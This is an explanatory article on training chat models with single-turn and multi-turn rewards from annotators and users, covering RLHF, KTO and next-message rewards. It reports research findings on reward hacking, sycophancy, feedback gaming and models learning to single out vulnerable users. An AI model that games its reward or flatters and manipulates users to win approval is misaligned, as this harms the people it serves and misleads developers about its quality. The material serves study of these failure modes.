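# Single-turn and multi-turn reward in training language models on user feedback

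## How chat models are trained on feedback

A chat model is a language model that developers have adapted to answer people in conversation. Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and does little else. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a chat model, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

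Chat models are trained partly on feedback. People, or programs standing in for them, judge the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of replies they judge better more likely. Each judgement is expressed as a number called the reward. A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. Single-turn training rewards each reply on its own, while multi-turn training also gives a reply a share of the rewards from later turns in the same conversation. Only multi-turn training credits a reply for its effect on the user's later messages. A model can earn that credit by helping people over time or by manipulating them.

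### One reply, from prompt to update

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most current versions descend from the one OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI first trained the base model to imitate answers written by contractors, then trained it on feedback.

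In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The user's message is drawn from a dataset of prompts, and the model produces several replies to it. In this setting the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in a given context. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another calls the stress normal and suggests a single practice run followed by rest. A labeller then ranks the replies. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine replies per prompt. Nine replies give 36 pairs, each with a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked reply.

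Nobody can rank every reply that training will go on to produce, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes in a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two of them gives the chance that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. The human rankings behind these scores are noisy. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for the task.

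Training can now continue without people. The policy writes replies to further prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used recent variant in which the policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four replies to the nervous presenter score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the last reply more likely and the first two less likely, and leaves the third roughly where it was.

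A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose rankings it learned from, and a policy trained hard enough against it learns to produce replies that score well without being good. Partly for this reason, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When Baldo and colleagues trained models for a long time, their counselling model came to open about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and almost every story from their creative-writing model contained the word "galactic". The reward model's scores kept rising while scores on outside tests fell.

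The episode ends once the model's reply is scored. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine where each pull brings one payout. The next prompt comes from the dataset and has nothing to do with the previous reply. Training doesn't take into account what the user would have written back.

The horizon is the number of turns whose rewards count when training reinforces a reply. In standard RLHF the horizon is one, so the calming reply to the presenter is judged only on its own score. With a horizon of three, it would also get part of the credit for the next two replies, one to the presenter's draft of the slides and one to a question about timing.

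RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training, and not the fastest-growing part. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is right or software passes its tests. Baldo and colleagues argue that reward models built on human preferences remain valuable for open-ended work, where nobody can fully specify a good reply. The main alternative for such work is a language model that grades replies against a written list of criteria. Manipulation would matter most in conversations such as those where a frightened person seeks advice, and these still depend on somebody's judgement because no program can check whether the advice was good.

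### When the prompt is already a conversation

A prompt can contain earlier turns, so single-turn methods can train on multi-turn conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes the standard way to do this. In a recorded conversation of six turns, everything up to and including the user's sixth message becomes the prompt, and the model is trained only on the sixth reply. Lambert reports that annotators usually give a preference only on the final reply, and that the training calculation leaves out the earlier turns. Where annotators have judged every reply, developers can cut the conversation into six prompts of increasing length, which gives six training examples, each with a horizon of one. If the policy writes a new third reply, the fourth prompt still contains the old one and the user's reaction to it.

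So the horizon can't be inferred from the length of the transcript. A better test is whether the setting is static or interactive. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), calls a setting static if the history is fixed in advance, and interactive if the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. Multi-turn training requires an interactive setting, but that isn't quite enough, since a developer could let a conversation continue and still reinforce each reply by its own score alone.

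Baldo and colleagues ran both kinds of training on the same counselling task. In the single-turn version, the policy reads a conversation between a patient and a counsellor, writes the next reply and receives a score. In the multi-turn version, another language model plays the patient and answers, the policy replies again, and so on for up to four replies. The reward is the average of the scores, and training applies it to all the replies together, so an early reply that gets the patient talking also gets credit for improving the later replies.

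A simulated user is a language model that plays the user's part, or gives the user's rating, during training or testing. Anyone can make a crude one by telling a chatbot to pretend that it has a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The chatbot will write the first message and then respond to whatever advice it gets, thousands of times if needed. Real people won't do that on demand, which is one reason multi-turn training is harder to set up than single-turn training. Baldo and colleagues note that developers still typically train chat models on one user-facing reply at a time.

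### Paid annotators and users

The judgements can come from annotators paid by the developer or from people using the product. Paid annotators work from long written instructions. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at around $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. Annotators also mostly judge other people's conversations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had not written the customers' prompts and might misread what the customers wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues argue that the central weakness of RLHF is that it optimises for preferences defined by researchers, which everyday users may not share.

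User feedback includes ratings, emoji reactions, follow-up messages and anything else people do while using the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that it appeals to companies because the data is free and keeps arriving, satisfied users are good for business, and the model can adapt to individual tastes. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days, had included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

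User feedback can be a sparse, noisy and biased training signal. Han and colleagues used "Love" reactions, hearts that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a reply, but only about one message in a thousand received one. The reward model they trained on these reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. In *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) kept annotators' preferences as the main reward for the company's social chat characters because they found that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, to select examples for the model to imitate.

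Training on feedback from real users can still be single-turn. In Han and colleagues' data, each training example consists of up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, one reply, and a label for whether that reply got a heart.

Williams and colleagues point out that a policy generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. When users give the feedback, their own messages are part of the prompt. If someone mentions living alone, distrusting doctors and having nobody else to talk to, the policy can use those details in its reply, which the same person then rates. It can therefore learn to treat different judges differently. Williams and colleagues allow one exception, for annotators who hold the conversation themselves, as some of Nie and colleagues' annotators did. So whether the judge's own words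 are in the prompt matters much more than whether the judge is paid.

A model trained on user feedback may learn to get good feedback by means that do not serve the user, which Williams and colleagues call feedback gaming. Han and colleagues saw a mild case. Users often send a heart at the end of a friendly chat, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, their model began closing its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This does little harm. The greater concern is users whom a model can lead by harmful means to give positive feedback, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable. For example, a model may get positive feedback from someone who badly wants to hear that a bad idea is good simply by agreeing.

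### Learning from a thumb

Thumbs-up ratings don't fit easily into the pipeline described above. A reward model like InstructGPT's learns from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, but a user normally sees and rates only one reply. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on such comparisons without a reward model, has the same requirement. Han and colleagues instead trained their reward model to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also drops the separate reward model and needs only a set of replies marked good and a set marked bad.

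For each reply y to a prompt x, KTO asks how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the starting model was:

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In this formula, π is the current policy and π_ref is the starting model. A reply that has become twice as likely has an r of about 0.69. KTO compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model overall. Training increases σ(β(r − z₀)) for good replies and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for bad ones, and the constant β sets how quickly the effect levels off. If the policy makes good replies more likely through an indiscriminate change, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes good replies. Because σ flattens out at both ends, examples very far from the reference point have little effect on training. This gives some protection against mistaken clicks, but it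 can also mean that the policy learns little from examples that are correctly labeled but hard.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains, by a factor of about 2.25 for the median person in their experiments. KTO keeps the reference point. It also has separate weights for good and bad examples, but these are equal by default and are mainly used to compensate when there are many more examples of one kind than the other.

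Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. Most of the data came from preference pairs they had split in half, so the results show that unpaired labels can be enough to train on, but not that real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are good labels.

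Williams and colleagues chose KTO for their experiments because it suits the data that companies get for free, and they used simulated users to supply the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Single-turn training scores each reply only on its own rating, so it doesn't directly reward a model for making users dependent, changing their minds or bringing them back the next day. But users rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Williams and colleagues' models learned to single out vulnerable users even though each conversation was only one reply long.

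## What a single-turn reward leaves out

In training, the objective is the quantity that the policy should maximise. The gradient is the direction in which adjusting the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, increases the objective fastest. Single-turn and multi-turn training have different objectives, and their gradients differ mainly in how much credit a reply gets.

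### The single-turn objective

Let x be the context, meaning everything the policy reads before it replies. Let y be the reply and r(x, y) its score. The single-turn objective is the average score:

J₁(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], where x comes from D and y from π_θ(· | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the policy with those parameters, D for a fixed dataset of prompts, and E for an average over many samples. Lambert derives this formula from the general reinforcement learning objective, which adds up rewards over many steps. The formula has no such sum because in standard RLHF the reply does not determine the next prompt. Most training runs also subtract the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, multiplied by a constant β.

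The gradient, as Cai (2025) writes it in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, is:

∇J₁ = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the change in the parameters that makes reply y more likely in context x. Training samples a reply, computes this change and multiplies it by the reply's score, so it reinforces high-scoring replies most. The logarithm prevents replies from getting extra reinforcement just because the policy produces them often. Trainers normally subtract a baseline from the score, such as the group average described earlier. Cai shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the reply.

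Nothing in D depends on θ, so changing the policy changes the replies but not the contexts. Cai points out that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to this form if actions don't affect what happens next, and traces the approach to machine translation systems that learned from user feedback. That condition seems reasonable for translation, since the translation of one sentence usually has little effect on the next sentence somebody submits. It is false in a conversation, because people respond to what they have just read.

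### The multi-turn objective

In a conversation of T turns, only the first context comes from the dataset. The policy writes y₁, the user answers with a message u₂, and the second context is the first one with y₁ and u₂ added to the end. The objective is now the average total score:

J_T(θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

where r_t is short for r(x_t, y_t). Ma, in *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, derives the gradient for problems of this kind:

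∇J_T = E[ Σ_t G_t · ∇ log π_θ(y_t | x_t) ], where G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

The weight G_t is called the reward-to-go. In a conversation of six turns, the third reply gets credit for scores three to six.

Under reward-to-go, the third reply in a conversation gets no credit for the first two scores, because it can't affect what came before it. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its teaching pages on reinforcement learning, proves that earlier rewards contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Its example is somebody who has an even chance each morning of going for a jog or going to work early. Knowing what happened before the choice doesn't change those odds, but if you learn that they went to work early, you know they didn't jog. Baldo and colleagues gave all four replies in a conversation the same credit, which does little harm because the earlier scores add noise but cancel out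 on average. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training with simulated users, tried reward-to-go alongside other schemes, including one that gives every turn the same reward.

Reward-to-go can credit quite different kinds of behaviour. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe a chatbot that doesn't have enough information to answer well. Asking for details may be better than answering straight away, but a rater can hardly tell without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it. Multi-turn training gives the question credit for the better answer that follows. Their other example is a seller who opens with too high a price. The opening looks like a mistake by itself, but it can be part of a strategy that gets more money out of the buyer, and multi-turn training would credit that too.

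Many trainers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … At γ = 0 only r_t is left, which is the same as a horizon of one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) calls this myopic optimisation. If a developer uses it in live conversations, the policy's earlier replies help create the contexts it later responds to, but training doesn't reward it for creating good contexts or penalise it for creating bad ones.

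### Credit without a model of the user

One might picture multi-turn training as calculating how a small change in wording would alter the user's mood, how the mood would alter the next message, and how the message would alter the next score. On this view, single-turn training would be safe because it leaves out this calculation.

Neither kind of training does this calculation. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of the policy's choices and the user's:

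P(conversation) = p(x₁) · π_θ(y₁ | x₁) · P(u₂ | x₁, y₁) · π_θ(y₂ | x₂) · …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The user's terms, such as P(u₂ | x₁, y₁), don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. Ma remarks that this is lucky, since nobody has a formula for these terms. Training therefore requires only sampled conversations and their scores.

The reply still affects the user, and that effect shows up in later scores. If conversations score well after a certain kind of reassurance, training makes that reassurance more likely. The update is the same whether the later scores rose because the reassurance helped the user or because it misled them.

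This method of assigning credit is noisy. If a user is upset about a late train and writes an angry message to the chatbot, the chatbot's previous reply gets part of the blame, and only averaging over many conversations removes the error. Single-turn training avoids this particular noise because it doesn't use the user's next message.

Developers don't differentiate through the user, even when the user is a neural network they could inspect. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent in conversation with a simulated user with frozen parameters. The agent reads the simulated user's messages, but the update applies only to the agent's own words. The simulated user also produced private thoughts about each reply, which a separate model turned into coaching notes for training the agent. No gradient passes back through the simulated user in this step either.

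### A worked example

Suppose the nervous presenter from earlier sends the chatbot a draft with far too many slides. The chatbot has two possible replies.

The honest reply, which tells the presenter to cut half the slides, scores 0.7. The presenter comes back discouraged and asks a difficult question about what to cut, and the next turn scores 0.5.

The flattering reply calls the slides excellent. It scores slightly lower, at 0.6, because it ignores an obvious problem. The presenter returns in a good mood and asks an easy question, and the next turn scores 0.9.

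The policy chooses with a two-option softmax. Each reply has a number called a logit, z, and the probability of the flattering reply is:

p_F = e^{z_F} / (e^{z_F} + e^{z_H})

If the logits are equal, each reply has a probability of 0.5. For a policy this simple, the gradient on the flattering reply's logit works out as:

∂J/∂z_F = p_F · (1 − p_F) · (R_F − R_H)

R_F and R_H are whatever training counts for the flattering and the honest reply. In single-turn training that is the immediate score, and over two turns it is the total, 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for flattery and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 for honesty. So:

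Single-turn: 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025

Two turns: 0.25 × (1.5 − 1.2) = +0.075

Single-turn training makes flattery less likely, but training over two turns with the same policy, replies and user makes it more likely, and this effect is three times as strong.

Sampling gives the same figure without any knowledge of the presenter, whose reaction enters only through the conversation totals, 1.5 with the flattering reply and 1.2 with the honest one. Half the sampled conversations contain the flattering reply. A small increase in z_F raises the log-probability of that reply at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the honest one at the same rate. Multiplying each rate by its conversation total and averaging gives 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5 × 1.2) = 0.375 − 0.300 = 0.075.

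Now suppose the scorer likes compliments too, so the flattering reply gets 0.8 straight away. The single-turn gradient becomes 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.7) = +0.025, so single-turn training favours flattery as well.

A longer horizon can also work against flattery. The presenter might believe the compliment, give a talk that runs far over time and come back furious, so that the next turn scores only 0.1. The table compares the three cases. In each, the honest reply scores 0.7 and then 0.5.

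| Flattering reply's score now | Score of the next turn | Single-turn gradient | Two-turn gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.025 | +0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.025 | −0.075 |

In the last case, only the two-turn version discourages flattery. Single-turn training ignores delayed harm as thoroughly as it ignores delayed gains.

A short horizon protects against only some flattery. If the flattered presenter's next turn scores 0.9, two-turn training favours flattery whenever its immediate score is above 0.3, because 0.3 + 0.9 equals the honest total of 1.2. Single-turn training favours it only above 0.7. Shortening the horizon therefore reverses the result when flattery's immediate score is between 0.3 and 0.7, where it scores lower than honesty at first but higher over both turns. Above 0.7, both kinds of training favour it.

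The two updates use the same formula with different scores. Replacing 0.6 and 0.7 with 1.5 and 1.2 in the single-turn formula gives the two-turn update. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) turned this into a practical method in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. They collect complete conversations, add up the reward that followed each reply, and train a model to predict that total for any new reply. Then they run an ordinary single-turn algorithm with the predictions as its scores. They prove that if the predictions are accurate and the new policy's replies have predicted totals at least as high as the old policy's in every context, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. In practice, both the predictions and the policy improvement are approximate.

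The training loop looks exactly like standard RLHF, with one prompt, one reply and one score, but its horizon is the whole conversation because the score includes what happens later. The horizon therefore depends on what the reward model learned to predict, even when a developer reports training on one reply at a time. If the reward model learned to predict how good annotators thought a reply was, the horizon is one reply. If it learned to predict whether customers went on to buy something, one of the outcomes Jiang and colleagues have in mind, a reply can earn credit for wearing a customer down over the next ten messages.

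### Removing an incentive and removing an ability

Single-turn training gives a reply no credit for its effects on later turns. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with causal diagrams. The result is quite narrow, but it is useful because a policy trained this way gets no reward for giving up a good score now to put the user in a more generous mood later.

A single-turn reward can still reinforce manipulation that raises the score immediately. The standard case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. If the sycophantic reply gets the higher score, a single-turn reward reinforces it, as in the second row of the table. Farquhar and colleagues, who propose a form of myopic training as a safety measure, say that it cannot solve this problem. The problem may be worse if the user gives the score, because the reply may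 already have influenced them.

Single-turn training also leaves the model able to cause delayed effects. A base model's training text includes sales manuals, novels about swindlers and arguments between couples, which show how one remark can set up a later one. Nothing in the single-turn gradient specifically removes what the model learned from them. Farquhar and colleagues note that myopically trained agents can still behave in ways that work over long periods, just as language models trained to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can write coherent paragraphs. In their words, myopic training "just removes the incentive from RL".

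Suppose two replies to the presenter are equally good, except that one ends by suggesting that the presenter check with the chatbot before talking to any colleagues. If both score 0.7, the single-turn gradient is 0.25 × 0 = 0. Training neither encourages nor discourages the suggestion, so the reply stays about as likely as it was in the starting model. The penalty for moving away from that model also helps keep the reply's probability close to its starting value.

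The penalty also limits how far training suppresses behaviour that scores worse. Gao and colleagues give the solution for this kind of penalty. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the original scores, equal starting probabilities and an illustrative β of 0.1, two-turn training ends with the flattering reply at about 95%, counting the penalty on this reply alone. Single-turn training ends with it at about 27%. The single-turn policy therefore still flatters more than one presenter in four, and each of them comes back as cheerful as before, although training no longer counts that effect.

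The two-option policy is also simpler than a real model. It has a separate logit for each reply in a single context, whereas a chat model uses the same parameters in every context. A habit that training reinforces because it scores well in a one-reply exchange can therefore appear on the fifth turn of a long conversation, where it may have effects that nobody rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues raise a related worry that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, the model may pursue strategies over several turns that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged.

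## Rewards read from the user's next message

In single-turn training, a developer can score a reply before the user reacts, which ignores the reaction, or wait and compute a next-message reward from what the user writes or does immediately afterwards. The horizon is still one turn, but the reply gets credit for its effect on the user's next message.

If u is the user's next message, the score becomes f(x, y, u), and training increases its average over the messages the user might send:

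R(x, y) = E[ f(x, y, u) ], where u comes from P(u | x, y)

Like any other single-turn reward, R maps a context and a reply to a number, and the usual algorithms can maximise it. But R also depends on the user's behaviour, P(u | x, y), so a reply can score well because it helped or because it made a pleased message more likely in some other way.

For the presenter with too many slides, suppose the user's reaction scores 0.5 after the honest reply and 0.9 after the flattering one. The gradient for flattery is then 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.1. Two-turn training gave only +0.075 because it also included flattery's lower immediate score. Like any single-turn reward, the reaction score leaves out later harm, such as the talk running too long the next day. Basing approval on outcomes can therefore undo the protection that developers hope to get from myopic training.

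How serious this problem is depends on how the developer uses the message. Some methods turn it into a judgment of the reply, which rewards the model for pleasing the user. Others treat it as a correction and use it to work out what the reply should have been.

### Turning a reaction into a score

An early example comes from Chai Research, whose platform offers chatbots that play different characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model that predicts how engaging a reply is, using labels based on whether users continued the conversation, whether they asked for a different reply, and how many stars they gave. The researchers expected the first label to directly increase the average length of a conversation. That label rewards holding the user's attention, which isn't quite the same as pleasing them, because a reply gets the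 same label whether the user keeps writing out of enjoyment or to argue.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried similar signals as rough proxies for quality, including whether the user quit, how long the next message was, and its sentiment. In one version, a reply counted as good if the next message was positive and at least five words long. The paper acknowledges that a long message can be a tirade against the chatbot. It also tried counting everything the user wrote in the rest of the conversation, but couldn't train an effective scoring function that way.

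A recent method that takes very little compute scores the user's next message using keywords and similarity. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) give the message −1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and up to +1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue". They then measure how similar it is in meaning to the user's previous message, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. If the similarity is below 0.2, they shrink the score towards zero, because the user has probably changed the subject.

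The system keeps notes on each user's preferences, such as wanting every step shown in algebra. The score adjusts two vectors per user that help select which notes go into the prompt, and leaves the chat model's parameters unchanged. The system weights each adjustment by an estimate of how much the choice of notes was responsible for the user's reaction. After a strongly negative reaction, the weight is 0.9 if no retrieved note was relevant to the question, but only 0.2 if one was, since the fault then probably lay in the answer. Hao and colleagues found that without this weighting the vectors grew too large and drifted.

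The keyword score rewards pleasing the user, but a system that can only choose among notes has few ways to do that. The gains were also modest. Over 3,600 sessions with simulated users, the system completed 55.2% of maths and coding tasks, compared with 54.4% for a system that wrote itself a summary after each session. That difference was not significant, but users typed less, about 194 tokens per session instead of 208.

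Keywords can't separate "thanks" from "thanks for nothing". Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a large language model read the follow-ups in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It sorted them into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues dropped the neutral class, numbered the other four from 1 to 4, and trained a reward model to predict the number from the conversation and the reply, without seeing the follow-up. The reward is the expected class:

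R = 1 + P(class above 1) + P(class above 2) + P(class above 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. To get more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the same user had reacted well to a nearby reply on a similar topic. Both are reasonable guesses about satisfaction, but a confusing reply can also prompt a follow-up question.

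Some users complained when ChatGPT had rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the 186,000 in the final dataset. When they left the corrections out, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive prompts, where the refusal was the better reply, while it rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was better.

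Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. For each prompt, the policy generated eight replies, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. When the replies were generated in advance rather than during training, the average reached only 58.6%.

This method rewards predicted satisfaction, so it is one of the methods that reward pleasing users, though accuracy seems to be a fair part of what pleases them. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a better-looking one, the larger version of the method's reward model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about long, wrong answers. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions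 and open-ended writing, and wouldn't show whether a policy pleased users in ways that harmed them.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues tested the same idea live on Meta's assistant. A reaction button works like a next message here, since the user presses it after reading the reply. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was also of this kind. They chose the "Love" reaction partly because it correlated with retention. Among new users, a first-day rate of Love reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For a thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

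They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The predictions came from their reward model, which had been trained on a million examples. The three versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Messages containing "bye" |
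|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model's average score predicted the rate of hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the assistant. But hearts are so rare that a 28% gain means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The gain also came with a considerable drop in helpfulness.

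The goodbyes follow from users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a friendly chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both heart-trained models learned to close the conversation, and they ended their replies with about half as many questions, such as how else they could help. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Users may well leave a heart because a conversation went well, but ending a conversation was easier for the policy to learn than having a good one.

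Chai's label would have had the opposite effect, since a goodbye tends to end the conversation. The habits a model learns from a next-message reward depend heavily on which user reaction the developer counts.

Han and colleagues' method rewards pleasing the user, and it worked mostly by making replies more cheerful. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where someone might also depend on a chatbot's approval. The experiment measured reactions, helpfulness and safety scores, but not whether the warmer replies were good for the people who liked them.

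### Using the reaction as a correction

A message such as "could you add some numbers?" indicates both that the reply fell short and how to improve it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the model its earlier reply and the user's feedback and have it write a revised reply. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the revision over the original reply in the original context. The model should then include numbers from the start when someone makes a similar request.

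This method extracts corrections, so the original reply gets no reward when the user is pleased, because praise doesn't lead to a rewrite. The method also has plenty of material. Jin and colleagues, who also used WildChat, classed 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback, or about 36% excluding opening messages. Peng and colleagues' figure for negative follow-ups in the same collection was much lower, at 17%, mainly, it seems, because Jin and colleagues also counted users who refined their request without complaining. Both teams found very little praise.

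To test the method, Jin and colleagues had a language model judge replies from the point of view of 100 WildChat users whose past conversations it could read. Llama 3.1 8B beat ChatGPT's original replies 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. A control model trained on answers written without the earlier reply or the user's feedback reached 46.3%. So most of the improvement came from training on better answers in general, and about six points came from what the users had written. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons.

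Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and removed other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The corrections come from users, but the method still relies on a conventional reward model to select which ones to accept.

Jin and colleagues also tried a second method for requests with no useful follow-up. A reward model scores candidate replies against a summary of the user's long-term preferences, and training favours the reply that fits it best. This rewards pleasing a particular user without using that user's reaction to the new reply. The method reached 51.3% on the same test.

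Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. Their method, called self-distillation, compares the model with itself. The model writes a reply, and the user answers. The developer then puts the user's answer into the prompt, as a hint about the future, and computes how likely the model would have been to write each token of its reply with that hint in view. For token y_i, with y_<i for the tokens before it, the training signal is:

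A_i = log( π(y_i | x, u, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) )

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers in a full sentence, and the user complains. Adding the complaint to the prompt makes the extra words less likely. Suppose the probability of one extra token falls from 0.6 to 0.15. Its signal is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39, so training makes that token less likely. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 would get a signal of about +0.69, and training would make it more likely.

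This method gives every token its own signal instead of one score for the whole reply, and it needs no reward model. It also handles changes of subject well. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email, because the arithmetic question was irrelevant to how the email should be written.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every test, including a rise from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general helpfulness. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard prompts in maths and coding. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B had smaller gains, and its score on the hard prompts fell by 0.6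 points. The gains were modest on average, but they came from messages that users hadn't written as training data.

The same method adapts quickly to one user. Qwen3-4B learned to write for a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, and after 50 interactions it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model changed its style to match.

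### When the correction is wrong

Self-distillation mostly extracts corrections, but it doesn't separate good corrections from bad ones, so it can teach sycophancy when a user objects to an unwelcome truth. If the nervous presenter answers the honest reply with "You're being too negative, the slides are fine," the model with that message in its context gives the critical words a lower probability and the soothing ones a higher probability. Jin and colleagues' method could also produce a rewrite that gives in to the user, and whether that rewrite passes the filter would depend on the reward model's score.

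Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about the user and the model, the log-ratio for the whole reply equals the user's own hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. Training then moves the model towards whatever that user prefers. They warn that users could steer a continually updated model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, and that their method does not by itself distinguish harmless from adversarial feedback.

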